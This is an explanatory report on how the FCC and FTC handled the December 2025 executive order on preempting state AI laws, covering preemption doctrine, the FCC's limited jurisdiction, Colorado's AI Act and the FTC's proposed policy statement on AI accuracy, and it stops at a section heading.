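# The FCC and the FTC under the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

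## What the order asked of the two agencies

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which is aimed at state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), on December 11, 2025. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and cable, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws. By early December 2026, the only document to result from these assignments was a policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026. So far as the public record shows, the FCC had opened no proceeding on an AI standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the year's main attempts to override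 state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute".

The order followed two failed attempts in Congress to pause state AI regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), an attempt to put the same moratorium into a defense bill did even worse, and Trump then turned to an executive order. Meanwhile, states kept legislating, and the law firm Ropes & Gray counts 38 that adopted AI laws in 2025. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, when Keith (2026) covered a Washington debate on the subject in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

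Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty separate state regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws reach beyond state borders. His example of bias was the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination that Colorado has since replaced. The Trump administration wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Section 7 of the order bases a legal theory on this complaint.

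### The text and the deadlines

The order also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, under Section 4, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The FCC's deadline starts when this list is published. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers (the companies that put a model to use) to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Being listed does not invalidate a law, but it can cost the state some federal broadband money. The Secretary also had to identify laws for a Justice Department task force to challenge in court.

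Section 6, on the FCC, is a single sentence. Within 90 days of that publication, the FCC chairman "shall" consult the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and open a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a national standard for what developers report and disclose about their AI models, one that "preempts conflicting State laws". The only firm duty is to open a proceeding. "Whether to adopt" lets the FCC decide against a standard, and a notice of inquiry, the FCC document that gathers information and proposes no rule, would probably have satisfied the wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) read the passage more ambitiously, as looking to the FCC for binding, preemptive regulations, which is a fair description of a finished standard but not of what the chairman was required to deliver.

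The sentence also doesn't specify what a developer would report, to whom, or in how much detail. Which state laws count as "conflicting" depends on whether the FCC sets a minimum or a maximum. A stricter state disclosure law can coexist with a federal minimum, but a federal maximum would probably displace it. The plan is also in some tension with section 4, which treats compulsory disclosure to states as a possible First Amendment violation. A federal disclosure standard would face the same constitutional limit. Davis Wright Tremaine makes this point about federal AI legislation.

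Section 7 requires more of the FTC, and its heading, which refers to the preemption of "State Laws Mandating Deceptive Conduct", already assumes that some state laws mandate deception. The FTC chairman had 90 days from the signing of the order to issue a policy statement on how the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. Agencies routinely write such guidance, but this statement, unusually, "must explain the circumstances under which" the ban on deception preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The drafters assumed that such circumstances exist and left the FTC to describe them, rather than asking it whether the ban preempts those laws. As Moriarty reconstructs the theory, a law like Colorado's makes an AI model deceive consumers, which the FTC Act forbids, so the two laws conflict.

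The order does not define "truthful outputs", and Ropes & Gray considers it uncertain how the phrase applies to AI models. One difficulty is that models learn from data that may itself reflect discrimination, such as past decisions on hiring or lending. A model trained on biased hiring records might give a qualified applicant a low score. That score could accurately reflect the pattern in the records but poorly predict how well the applicant would do the job. The order provides no way to decide which of these facts determines whether the output is truthful.

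The FTC's statement and the Commerce evaluation were both due on March 11, 2026, 90 days after December 11, 2025, so the FTC could not count on seeing Commerce's list before writing its own explanation. The FCC's deadline depended on when Commerce published. If the Secretary had published on March 11, the FCC would have had until June 9, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that neither the FTC nor Commerce had met the March deadline. Nobody could sue under the order to make them act faster, because section 9 states that it creates no enforceable rights.

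The order exempts some kinds of state law, but only from the legislative recommendation that two White House advisers were to prepare. Section 8(b) lists these exemptions as child safety protections, AI computing and data center infrastructure, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Sections 6 and 7 contain no exemptions. The order's text would therefore allow the FCC to consider a standard that displaces a state's disclosure rules for children's chatbots, and would allow the FTC's explanation to cover a child safety law that changes what a model tells its users.

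### How federal law displaces state law

Trump's executive order did not suspend any state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law must be a statute that Congress enacted or a regulation that an agency issued with Congress's authorization. Ropes & Gray points out that an executive order on its own is neither.

Preemption also has to be established in court. A company can raise it as a defense when a state takes enforcement action, or can sometimes sue state officials beforehand to block enforcement. One state can challenge another state's law if it can show its own injury. The federal government can sue a state directly, though Ropes & Gray warns that judges may look closely at its standing here because the order acknowledges that no national AI standard exists. Companies have to obey a state law until a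 court strikes it down.

Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states it in words. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts can also infer preemption where Congress wrote nothing explicit. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add their own rules, as in nuclear safety.

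Conflict preemption applies when a particular state law conflicts with a particular federal law. One kind of conflict, called impossibility, arises when nobody can obey both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue makers of generic drugs under state law for failing to strengthen a warning label, because federal law required the label to match the brand-name drug's. Another kind arises when a company could obey both laws, but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The federal safety regulation in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints and phase them in gradually. The Court held that a state lawsuit faulting Honda for leaving out an airbag would defeat that plan.

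The federal law in *Geier* was a Department of Transportation regulation. It could displace state law because Congress had given the department power to issue it. An FCC disclosure standard would need a similar grant of power, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds the statutory basis for such a standard unclear.

The FTC faces a different difficulty. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so section 7 of the order has to rely on a conflict between federal and state law. Judges deciding whether a conflict exists treat the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone", a phrase Adkins and colleagues quote from the Supreme Court. The Court has also at times presumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly intended it to. Consumer protection looks like a strong candidate for that presumption, since states enforce their own consumer laws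 alongside the FTC Act and the FTC regularly works with them. But states cannot rely on the presumption entirely, because the Court has decided several preemption cases without mentioning it. Justice Clarence Thomas's position may also help the states, since he rejects obstacle preemption altogether as inconsistent with the Constitution.

### What a policy statement can do

A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads a law or intends to enforce it. Unlike a rule, which binds the companies it covers, a policy statement binds nobody by itself. If the FTC accused a company of deception after issuing one, it would still have to prove a violation of the FTC Act. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as a "Notice" with no effective date. The law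 firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and finds it "curious" that the FTC asked for public comment on this one.

Soon after Trump signed the order, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that an FTC policy statement has no preemptive effect on state law, but that FTC policies can still lead to investigations and sanctions. This would put more pressure on companies than on states. A developer that changed its model to satisfy a state law might face FTC questions about whether the change deceived its customers. Some developers might then prefer to fight the state law or leave that state's market.

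The FTC's test for deception comes from an older policy statement, which FTC (1983) sent as a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Drawing on earlier cases, the commission set out three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not need to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. The FTC looks at it from the viewpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react.
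3. The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats information about safety, cost or effectiveness the same way.

The letter uses examples to show what counts as deceptive. Selling "Danish pastry" made in the United States is not deceptive, even if a few customers believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was an obvious exaggeration, but this defense failed because the company's other inflated claims made buyers more likely to take the phrase seriously.

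All three elements concern what a seller leads buyers to believe about a product. A chatbot's false answer is therefore not automatically deceptive, and a company that openly tunes its model may not be deceiving anyone. To apply the test to a state law on AI outputs, the FTC would have to show that consumers reasonably expect outputs without the change the law requires, that the company created this expectation or failed to correct it, and that the difference matters to consumers' choices. Moriarty argues that a company could have complied with both the original Colorado law and the FTC Act by disclosing that it was following Colorado's requirements. The disclosure would have to be prominent because, under the 1983 letter, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. If Moriarty is right, the FTC cannot argue impossibility preemption and must rely entirely on obstacle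 preemption.

### How far a president can direct the commissions

Trump worded the order as a command to both chairmen, although Congress designed the FTC to have some independence from the White House. When he signed it, the FTC Act allowed a president to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty, a limit the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Trump had already dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, despite that limit. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the FTC exercises executive powers when it issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. It also held that a president must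 be able to remove at will the people who exercise those powers.

Two days later the FTC, which by then had no commissioners from the opposing party, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed statement. Nothing on the record links the vote to the ruling, and the statement was already months late. In the press release from the FTC (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson said public comments would help the commission write a final policy that advances President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

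*Slaughter* did not decide anything about the FCC, but the Congressional Research Service expects its reasoning to apply to other commissions with similar powers. The Communications Act, the FCC's main statute, also contains no express for-cause limit on removal. A president can therefore dismiss an FTC commissioner who ignores an instruction, and very probably an FCC commissioner too. The power to dismiss officials does not expand their agencies' legal authority, so a White House instruction cannot give the FCC power over AI developers if the Communications Act does not. Section 9 also requires the agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and leaves their statutory authority unchanged.

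## The FCC and a federal AI disclosure standard, September 2025 to December 2026

The FCC began asking about state AI laws ten weeks before Trump signed the order. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended that the agency evaluate whether such laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. On September 30, 2025, the FCC opened two proceedings on state and local obstacles to building communications networks, one for wireline (cables and fiber) and one for wireless, and asked about AI laws in both. Neither proceeding dealt with what AI developers should disclose, the subject the order later assigned to the FCC.

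### What the FCC asked in September 2025

The wireline document, the FCC's *Build America* (2025), is a notice of inquiry. Most of it concerns the delays and charges telecom companies face when seeking local governments' permission to lay cable along public streets. Some companies had complained of having to supply surveillance cameras for the police or repave whole blocks after a small cut in the road. In a single sentence near the end, the FCC asked if it should consider whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications service. It did not define AI or give any AI law as an example.

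The FCC proposed rules for wireless networks but only asked questions about AI. Bonner and Tate (2025), in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*, reported that the FCC asked how state AI rules keep carriers from using AI to improve their service. The FCC also invited commenters to "provide legal theories" under which sections 253 and 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act would let it preempt those rules.

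Chairman Brendan Carr cited the same two sections at an industry conference that week. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, he said states might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that the FCC might help streamline those rules. Commissioner Olivia Trusty was also open to looking into the issue. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the only Democrat, voted for the inquiry but wrote that the FCC's authority over state AI laws was "dubious at best" and warned against reviving an effort that had already failed in Congress.

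At most, these questions could lead to a ruling that some state AI law unlawfully obstructs telecom companies. The standard in the order would instead impose federal duties on the companies that build AI models, so the FCC would need authority over those companies.

### Sections 253 and 332

Section 253(a) of the Communications Act bars state and local legal requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. States may still impose requirements that treat competitors alike and are necessary for purposes such as public safety or consumer rights, and they may manage their own streets and charge fairly for their use. If a state requirement violates this rule, section 253(d) requires the FCC to preempt it "to the extent necessary" to correct the violation.

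The FCC reads "effect of prohibiting" broadly, so that a requirement violates the section if it materially inhibits a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal environment. In 2018 the FCC applied this reading in two decisions, one against local moratoria on network construction and one against high fees for small wireless antennas. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld nearly all of both decisions in 2020. The FCC also believes it can declare a whole category of state laws unlawful without waiting for a company to complain about a particular law.

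Because section 253 covers any state legal requirement, whatever its subject, supporters of preemption needed to show only that a state AI law keeps a carrier from providing a telecommunications service, not that AI is itself such a service. INCOMPAS, a trade association, pointed to state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported that INCOMPAS called the idea "targeted" because it "does not regulate AI models writ large". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentioned software that finds and repairs network faults. The CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, argued that state requirements for AI studies, audits or disclosures can amount to an indirect moratorium. For example, if a state required an outside audit before a carrier could let software reroute traffic around a damaged cable, and the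 audit took a year, the carrier would have a reasonable complaint under section 253.

That argument needs evidence that the supporters had not produced. In *Sprint v. County of San Diego* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a rule must actually or effectively prohibit service, and that a mere possibility of prohibition is not enough. Nineteen states relied on this decision in *Reply Comments* (States of California, Colorado, et al., 2026), which they filed in the wireless proceeding in January. They wrote that the FCC had not even attempted the analysis, and that by requesting legal theories it was trying to "crowdsource legal authority".

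Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to Carr's reading before the September vote. In *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, Feld noted that Carr had described section 253 as protecting "modern infrastructure", a phrase that is not in the provision. The statute protects telecommunications services, and AI is not one. This is a good argument against using section 253 to shield AI companies, but a weaker one against INCOMPAS's request that the FCC protect carriers that use AI.

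Even a complete victory for INCOMPAS would not produce the standard that Trump asked for. Section 253 lets the FCC remove state requirements that block telecommunications service, but it does not let the agency require AI developers to report anything.

Section 332 is even narrower. The part the FCC cited, section 332(c)(7), limits how local governments regulate the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities, which in practice means towers and antennas. A city could violate it by refusing every antenna permit, but it is hard to see how a law about the contents of an AI safety report could violate it.

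### Why an AI model is not a telecommunications service

The Communications Act separates telecommunications from information services. Telecommunications means transmitting information the user has chosen, between points the user has specified, "without change in the form or content", as in an ordinary phone call. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or processing information "via telecommunications". The FCC has broad powers over telecommunications services but very limited powers over information services.

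A chatbot generates new text in response to a user's question, and a network carries that text back to the user. Because the chatbot does more than transmit, the states call AI a classic information service in their filing and compare it to ranking products on a shopping site or hailing a car through an app.

The FCC has also lost most of its authority over the network in between. Its dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, depended on whether broadband is a telecommunications service. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the FCC classified broadband as an information service, repealed its net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted the classification but threw out the ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC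 lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set that decision aside and held that broadband is an information service as a matter of law.

These rulings are awkward for Carr because Republican commissioners argued for years that the FCC should not regulate broadband, and they won. If the FCC has so little authority over the company that carries a chatbot's answers, it has an even weaker claim to authority over the company that trained the chatbot.

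Feld doubts that an AI model offered over the internet is even an information service, because an information service must reach its users "via telecommunications" and broadband no longer counts as telecommunications. That may go too far, since the Sixth Circuit wrote in its 2025 decision that everyone agreed that websites such as Netflix and Google offer information services, and those websites also reach their users over broadband. The FCC lacks direct authority over AI models on either view.

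### Ancillary jurisdiction

Under a power called ancillary jurisdiction, the FCC can sometimes regulate a service that Congress never assigned to it, if doing so is necessary to carry out its assigned duties. The FCC has used this power to preempt state regulation of internet phone calls, even though it never formally classified them as a telecommunications service. Ancillary jurisdiction is the most natural basis for FCC authority over AI because it doesn't require Congress to have mentioned the technology.

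Courts have limited the FCC's authority, most relevantly in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The FCC had required makers of television equipment to include technology that restricted the copying of digital broadcasts. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC because the agency's authority covered the transmission of a program, and the copying restriction operated after transmission ended. Public Knowledge reads the decision as excluding whatever happens before or after a transmission. A developer trains and tests a model before any customer's message crosses a network, so a duty to report on that work would fall outside the FCC's authority.

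An earlier ruling from the same court, *MPAA v. FCC* (2002), supports the same conclusion. The FCC had ordered broadcasters to provide spoken descriptions of on-screen action for viewers who could not see it. The court held that the agency's general authority over broadcasting did not let it require specific content that Congress had not authorized. A mandatory safety report is arguably also content required by an agency, and the FCC lacks even general authority over AI developers.

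Feld considered the other possible sources of authority and found none better. Section 201(b) forbids unreasonable practices, but only in telecommunications. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to act if broadband is not reaching all Americans in a timely way, which has little to do with AI disclosure. The FCC decided in 2018 that section 706 states a policy and grants no power. It could change its mind again, but judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute and would decide for themselves whether the new reading was the best one.

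### The attorneys general's letter

About a week after Trump signed the order, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia replied to the wireline inquiry in a letter. The California Attorney General's Office announced it on December 18 in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser led the group, which included two Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah. The attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide first, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

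In their letter, the attorneys general began with the same point about information services as Feld. They also argued that AI is too broad a category for the FCC to handle, because so much ordinary software uses it. They wrote that to oversee state regulation of decisions made by software, the FCC would have to regulate the whole economy, "from self-driving cars to the practice of law". They listed state laws on deepfakes, on rents that landlords set with algorithms, and on telling consumers when they are dealing with a machine, and found that none limits who can run a telecom network.

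They also invoked the major questions doctrine, as PYMNTS's *Coalition of State AGs Push Back Against FCC Proposal* (2025) describes. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides an issue of great economic or political importance. They also objected that the FCC had defined nothing, identified no state law and collected no evidence of harm, so nobody could comment properly on a possible ruling.

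The FCC could answer the last objection by publishing a more specific proposal. It could partly answer the complaint about breadth by limiting itself to carriers' own use of AI, as INCOMPAS suggested. But it cannot fix a lack of jurisdiction, which is the decisive objection to a disclosure standard aimed at AI developers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, filed a reply with two other organizations on December 18, and a similar one in the wireless proceeding on January 15, 2026. According to its own summary (EPIC, 2026), EPIC argued in the filings that Congress gave the FCC no such jurisdiction, and that the repeated failure of preemption in Congress is evidence that the policy is unpopular.

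### An example: California's SB 53

A federal standard would have to overcome state laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the day before the FCC opened its two proceedings. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

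It is uncertain whether the administration would target SB 53. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized the law by name, but the version Trump signed does not mention it. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thought this deletion made it "merely probable", rather than virtually certain, that the administration would target SB 53 and similar laws. Bullock also considered SB 53 a light burden, since the leading developers already write and publish the kind of safety protocols it requires.

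To preempt California's law, an FCC rule would need to cover the same developers and the same two subjects, safety protocols and incident reports. It would also have to limit how much disclosure states can require, since a company could otherwise file a short annual report with the FCC and still comply with California's law. The FCC would then have to explain how that limit serves a purpose Congress gave it.

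The FCC would next have to name a statute. Under section 253, it would have to show that making an AI company publish its safety protocol effectively prohibits someone from offering telecommunications service. The obvious argument, that SB 53 raises the price of the AI models carriers buy, falls far short of showing that. Section 253 also allows requirements that treat competitors alike and are necessary to protect public safety, and California would argue that SB 53 qualifies. Section 332 would not help, because SB 53 does not concern antennas. For ancillary jurisdiction, the FCC would need to identify an existing duty that it cannot perform unless AI developers report only to it. Neither Carr nor the commenters had suggested such a duty.

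The FCC might prefer to require no disclosure and declare that states may not require any. It took a similar approach to net neutrality in 2018, when it repealed most of its own rules and barred states from imposing theirs, but the D.C. Circuit vacated the bar on state rules in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019).

Congress could displace SB 53 by statute. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill's effect on California is unsettled, because Trahan proposed in November 2026 that state laws more protective than the bill should survive.

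### What happened after the order

Carr welcomed the assignment. In a statement published in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*, he praised Trump for targeting "excessive state regulations" that would put ideological bias into AI models. The day after the signing, Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr said the FCC would begin the proceeding.

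On December 17, 2025, Carr repeated the promise to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked him whether Congress or the president and his agencies had the authority to preempt state AI laws. Carr left that question open, answering, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). Gomez, also a witness, said that the Communications Act does not mention AI or authorize the FCC to preempt state laws on it. Carr also suggested at the hearing that the FCC is not an independent agency, which makes it harder to judge how open-minded he was.

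The proceeding had to wait for the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws, which starts the FCC's 90-day period. Commerce had not published the evaluation when Axios checked in April 2026, and neither agency responded to requests for comment. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months.

Some web pages, including AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, state that Commerce published its assessment on March 11, 2026. The AI Law Wiki page also lists SB 53 among the "onerous" laws. But March 11 was the deadline, which Commerce missed, and there is no sign that it published the assessment later. Broadband Breakfast's November 29, 2026, review of the year's preemption efforts mentions neither a Commerce list nor an FCC proceeding on AI disclosure. On this evidence, the FCC's deadline period never began, so Carr has not missed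 the deadline. However, he has not kept his promise to Congress, and the FCC was able to ask about state AI laws in September 2025 without a presidential deadline.

The wireline inquiry moved forward on June 25, 2026, when the FCC proposed rules in *Build America* (2026). The FCC would presume that a local government is unlawfully blocking a network if it takes more than 120 days to process an application, and would limit fees to the government's actual, direct costs. Any equipment or services that a government demands would count toward safe-harbor limits on those fees, and governments could not add requirements because a network also carries other services. Neither the proposals nor the FCC's press release (2026) mentions state AI laws, but the FCC said it was still evaluating complaints about particular state and local requirements and might open separate preemption proceedings. The public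 had until November 5 to file replies on the proposed rules (Federal Register, 2026).

The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August 2026, lists the agency's planned rulemakings. It includes the wireless proceeding from September 2025 and an older one on AI in unwanted robocalls and texts, but no standard for AI models. This is weak evidence that the FCC wasn't planning one, because the printed agenda covers only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on many small businesses and other small entities. It also leaves out the wireline proceeding, even though the FCC had proposed rules in it seven weeks earlier.

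The FCC's later work on AI concerned phone calls, where it has clear authority under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). That month, Chairman Carr also sent fellow commissioners a draft order against California rules that keep AT&T from shutting down its old copper phone network, Hearn (2026) reported in *FCC Targets California's COLR Regs in New Order Circulated by Carr*. The FCC's September 2025 notice of inquiry had asked about phone rules of that kind in the sentence just before its question on AI.

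## The FTC's route to a proposed statement, December 2025 to July 2026

Unlike the FCC, the FTC had a fixed deadline, March 11, 2026, which it missed by almost four months. In April, when Axios asked about the delay, Joseph Simonson, the agency's director of public affairs, replied that the statement "will come out very soon". The FTC released a draft on July 1. Some web pages give an earlier date. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), for example, lists March 11, the deadline, as the date the FTC issued the statement.

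The day before the deadline, the technology policy group TechFreedom had asked the FTC's two commissioners to take public comment before issuing a policy statement. The group wrote in *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) that earlier policy statements, such as the 1983 letter on deception, had summarized settled law. There was little settled law on AI. The FTC's website listed thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and none appeared to have ended in a ruling on the merits.

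TechFreedom also cited a 1999 executive order that requires agencies to consult state officials on policies that affect the states' powers. It added that the FTC had nobody likely to dissent, because both commissioners were from the same party. It quoted Chairman Ferguson's own 2024 objection to agencies announcing "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". TechFreedom also argued that judges give more weight to an agency's reading of a law if the agency has heard from the public. The FTC did eventually take comment, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced that decision.

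By then Colorado had repealed the law that Trump's order criticized. According to Moriarty, some observers had assumed that the FTC and the White House had quietly dropped the statement for that reason.

### The Colorado AI Act and its replacement

The original Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions included who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Developers and deployers both had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait.

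The word "impact" extended Colorado's law to disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, even if unintended. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the Trump administration also rejects this kind of liability in federal lending law. As Moriarty points out, Colorado did not expressly tell companies to build bias into their models. But a developer whose system turned down one group more often than others had a legal reason to adjust it, and the FTC's argument depends on that incentive.

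The law never took effect. Colorado's legislature postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, after criticism from industry. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. Three days later a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the court acted because a replacement was probably on the way. The court did not rule on the merits.

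Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026, after the state Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, to help make a decision about an individual. That can include ordinary scoring software not marketed as AI, but in most other respects the new law requires less of companies than the one it replaced.

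| | Original law (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must avoid algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing state discrimination laws apply |
| Deployers | Risk management policy, impact assessment, some annual reviews, notices to consumers | Notice before use; plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
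| Developers | Documentation that includes foreseeable risks of discrimination | Documentation of intended uses, training data, limitations and instructions |
| Start date | June 30, 2026, after a delay | January 1, 2027 |

The new law also lets people who receive an adverse decision ask the deployer to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the outcome. The attorney general enforces these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The start date is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the date as January 1, 2027, "unless delayed" by xAI's lawsuit, and PPC Land reports that the April court order also covered any law amending the original.

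The FTC objects to the new law's section on liability. It allows both developers and deployers to be held liable under existing state discrimination law when their technology contributes to a discriminatory decision. They share liability according to their relative fault. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the product in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. So the new law still gives developers some reason to alter a model, but less than the old law did.

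### How the FTC gets from marketing to deception

After the 2–0 vote on July 1, the FTC published the draft in the Federal Register on July 7 (91 FR 41638, docket number FTC-2026-0859). The public had until July 31 to comment.

The FTC first argues that companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their AI systems try to produce the best output that current technology and resources allow. As examples of explicit claims, it cites Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It bases the implicit claim on the nature of the product, because people buy AI systems as tools for solving problems. The explicit claims are weaker evidence than the FTC suggests. Anthropic, for instance, lists accuracy beside safety and does not promise to put accuracy first.

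The FTC then infers that if companies promise the best available answer, users can reasonably expect a system to aim for truth and accuracy in pursuing users' goals. The FTC adds that people now trust AI on health, money and personal relationships. It also cites a finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time, which PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The finding is good evidence that a hidden change could affect many people, but weak evidence of what those people think a developer has promised them.

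The FTC accepts that users want more than accuracy. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the agency as saying that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives". Users can also ask for something untrue, such as a short story.

The FTC objects when a company, without telling users, steers a system toward a goal they neither requested nor would expect. Its test, quoted by the law firm ZwillGen in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), is whether the company designed the system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". Other examples include avoiding politically sensitive subjects after public pressure and promoting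 the company's own policy views, according to the law firm Steptoe in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

Under the deception test, the misleading claim must also matter to consumers' choices. The FTC thinks it does, because customers may not get the product that the advertising described and may act on answers that the company deliberately made worse, so it concludes that undisclosed steering is likely to be deceptive. It relies only on the ban on deception, not on the separate ban on unfair practices, which would require it to weigh consumers' injuries against any benefits.

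The FTC considers customers misled in the same way whether a developer alters outputs to make money, to please its employees or to obey a state law, so it recognizes no defense for complying with state law. It argues that Colorado's original law pressed companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts in various contexts", even when the harm would come from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. In a footnote, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

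Suppose a company sells landlords software that predicts which applicants will pay their rent on time. The company notices that the software rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, worries about liability in Colorado and adjusts the scores. If the adjustment makes the predictions less accurate and the company still advertises them as the best it can produce, the FTC would probably say that the company deceived the landlords. If the company tells the landlords plainly about the adjustment, the FTC would have a much weaker case.

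### Claims about a model and statements by a model

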